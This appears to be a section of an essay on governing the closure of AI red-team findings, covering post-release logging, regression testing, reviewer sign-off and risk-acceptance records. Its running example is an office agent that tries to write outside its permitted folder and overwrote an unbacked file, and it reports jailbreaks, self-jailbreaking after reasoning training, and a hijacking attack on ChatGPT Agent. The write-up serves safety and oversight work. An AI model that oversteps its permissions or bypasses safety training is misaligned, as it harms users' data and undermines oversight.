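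The most useful check comes after release. The developer could close the office agent's finding provisionally, lock the permissions, and log every attempt to write outside the folder. If there are no attempts in the first 100,000 real tasks, the true rate of attempts is probably below 0.003 percent, a far lower limit than any retest could establish. This works like the effectiveness review that a nuclear plant does after a serious failure, though the plant may wait years for enough data. The agent might stop trying only because it can see that the folder is locked. The log would then show that customers are safe with the lock in place, but not that anyone could safely remove it.

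### Fixes that wear off

Developers keep training a model after fixing it, and the new training can undo the fix. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that after harmless training in step-by-step reasoning, language models can use reasoning to bypass their safety training. The models examined included small ones from DeepSeek and Microsoft.

This doesn't always happen. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, and *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reaches a similar conclusion about agents. Developers can't tell in advance whether a fix will last, so they should keep a regression test for each closed finding and rerun it on every later version.

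A developer that tests each of 500 closed findings 200 times will need 100,000 runs for every release. If each finding still has a harmless-looking failure rate of 0.1 percent, about 90 of the 500 will fail at least once. Reopening a finding after a single failure would therefore produce so many false alarms that people would soon learn to ignore them. If the developer reopens a finding only after two failures, it will get about nine false alarms and still catch 98 percent of the findings whose failure rate has returned to 3 percent.

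For the gravest findings, one failure should be enough to reopen the finding, even if this causes many false alarms. For the others, single failures should stay on file so that a pattern is visible if the same finding shows one failure in each of the next four releases. The training team also has to keep the regression tasks out of its training data, or the model will gradually memorize them and passing will no longer show that a problem is fixed.

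### Who should sign

A developer could ask any of four kinds of reviewer to approve a closure.

| | Separate internal group | Board of senior managers | Outside auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | Low in money, high in managers' time | High per finding | High, and slow |
| Expertise | Knows the model well | Broad, with little time for logs | Good, but few people have it | Depends on hiring |
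| Secrecy | No new exposure | No new exposure | Needs contracts and special access | Needs legal protection for what it sees |
| Legal exposure | Records exist that a court may demand | Same, and they show what managers knew | More people hold copies | The reader can also punish |
| Release pressure | Same employer | The same people may set the release date | Wants to be hired or invited again | Little |

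Managers will probably object first to the cost. Suppose a developer closes 10,000 findings a year, 200 of them serious. If an independent reviewer spends half a day on each serious finding and a second tester spends 15 minutes on each of the others, the work takes about 3,250 hours a year, or fewer than two full-time people. Computing for the confirmation runs could cost more than the staff time, but a developer that already runs automated tests around the clock can probably afford it.

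Finding the cause of a failure often requires the training team's knowledge of the model, but judging a closure mostly requires checking whether the agent still fails, and outsiders have been good at that. In 2025 CAISI found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that at first looked useless to an attacker. Its staff combined them with a hijacking attack to build a break-in that worked about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI*, 2025). OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

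OpenAI's work with UK AISI that year also weakens the objection about secrecy. OpenAI gave the institute access to unreleased safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week while OpenAI made fixes and the institute retested. The arrangement required custom engineering that a developer couldn't repeat for every finding.

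Outside testing also has risks. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 UK AISI detected unusual data transfers during its tests of OpenAI's models and took about an hour to contain them. Another testing partner, Irregular, reported a separate incident the next day. An auditor who only needs to check whether a finding was ready to close should therefore work from logs where possible, and run the model when the logs leave real doubt.

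A signed record shows that the company knew about a danger, which will worry its lawyers. But a company without such records is not much safer, because inspectors can work out what it knew from other documents, as they did at Philips Respironics. A file that gives the evidence and the reason for a decision at least lets the company defend the decision. Regulators could help by promising not to penalize a developer merely for recording a problem, although they should keep the right to act if the developer then ignores it.

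Release pressure is the hardest objection to answer, because it affects even well-meaning reviewers. An internal group needs at least a reporting line that protects it from cost and schedule pressure, as nuclear rules require for quality assurance staff. It also needs the power to block a release by withholding approval, as a drug maker's quality unit can. If the office agent can ship without the group's signature, the group will usually sign. Outside testers have no release date to meet, but when the developer grants access voluntarily, they may soften a judgment to keep that access.

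Regulators are poorly placed to sign off on the closure of individual findings. The NRC and the FDA do not routinely do this; they review a sample of the records afterwards. A regulator that approved every fix would share the blame for bad ones and could take months to approve urgent ones.

A sensible arrangement would have a second tester sign off on ordinary findings and a separate internal group sign off on serious ones after the group reruns part of the test. The office agent's finding is serious because the agent overwrote a file that had no backup. Senior managers would sign off only when the developer wants to accept a serious risk. An outside auditor would reread a random sample of closed findings alongside the original logs, and a regulator could read the auditor's reports.

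### Do independent signatures reduce repeats?

In the nuclear, drug and device industries, public records show that reviewers catch some errors and miss others, but there seems to be no published comparison of how often problems come back with and without an independent closure review. The case for independent review therefore rests on indirect evidence.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI is some of the best such evidence in AI. OpenAI reported that the institute found its safeguards against biological misuse became substantially stronger over several rounds. By the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off so many warnings while developing it that an ordinary user would probably have been banned. However, there was no comparison group, and OpenAI might have made some of the same repairs alone. The institute also looked for new attacks, so its work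 went beyond reviewing closures.

The GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cases are less encouraging, because UK AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's later models. This may reflect how hard jailbreaks are to prevent more than the quality of the review, since a broadly described finding is almost certain to recur in this field.

An AI developer could run the missing experiment on whether independent review keeps findings from coming back. Serious findings should all get an independent review, so the developer would leave them out and split the rest at random. The team that made the fix would decide when to close half of them, and an independent reviewer would decide for the other half. At the next release, the developer would retest all of them with tasks that neither the teams nor the reviewers had seen. If 20 percent of the team-closed findings came back and independent review cut that to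 10 percent, about 200 findings in each half would usually be enough to show the difference. A large developer might collect that many in a few months.

The experiment would probably underestimate the benefit, because teams that know a reviewer might read their work may do better on all of it. It would still provide much better evidence than the older industries have.

### Accepting a risk without losing it

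The team may also fail to fix the agent. Suppose that after three attempted fixes, the agent still tries to change a file outside its folder in 2 of 1,000 confirmation runs, and the developer wants to release it anyway with the permissions locked. This can be a good decision, but the record should list the finding as "accepted", because "closed" would hide the fact that the problem wasn't fixed.

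| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the developer accepts | Attempts to write outside the folder in 2 of 1,000 runs; true rate could be about 0.6% |
| Safeguard in the meantime | Write access limited to the folder; attempts logged |
| Reason | The stronger fixes made the agent noticeably worse at ordinary filing tasks |
| Owner | The head of the product, by name, who can switch the feature off |
| Disagreement | The tester who found the problem wanted to wait for the next model |
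| Expiry | 90 days or the next model, whichever comes first |
| What ends it sooner | Any write that gets past the lock, or a decision to offer access to the whole drive |

The risk's owner should be someone who can reverse the decision. If the record names a junior engineer, they will be blamed for a risk they can't do anything about. When the owner changes jobs, the risk needs a new owner the same day.

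The reason for closing a finding has to be specific enough for a later reader to check. "Low risk" is too vague, but a reader can test the claim that stronger fixes damaged ordinary filing, and can revisit it if someone finds a better method. Recording the tester's disagreement takes one line and gives the next reviewer somewhere to start.

If an acceptance continues by default after its expiry date, the date is only a reminder, which busy people may ignore. The developer should instead set the feature to switch off on that date unless the owner renews the acceptance with new test results. Renewals can also become a habit, as the postponements at Davis-Besse did, so each one could require a more senior signature than the last.

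Some risks have no realistic fix, and managers will complain that renewing each risk acceptance every 90 days wastes time. Yearly renewal would be reasonable for a model that will always be open to some jailbreak, provided the monitoring that the acceptance relies on is still running.

Someone also has to review the accepted risks together, because each decision covers only one. If the developer separately accepts ten unrelated failures, each at 0.3 percent, the agent will break some instruction in about 3 percent of its tasks, which is the rate that led the tester to open the first record.
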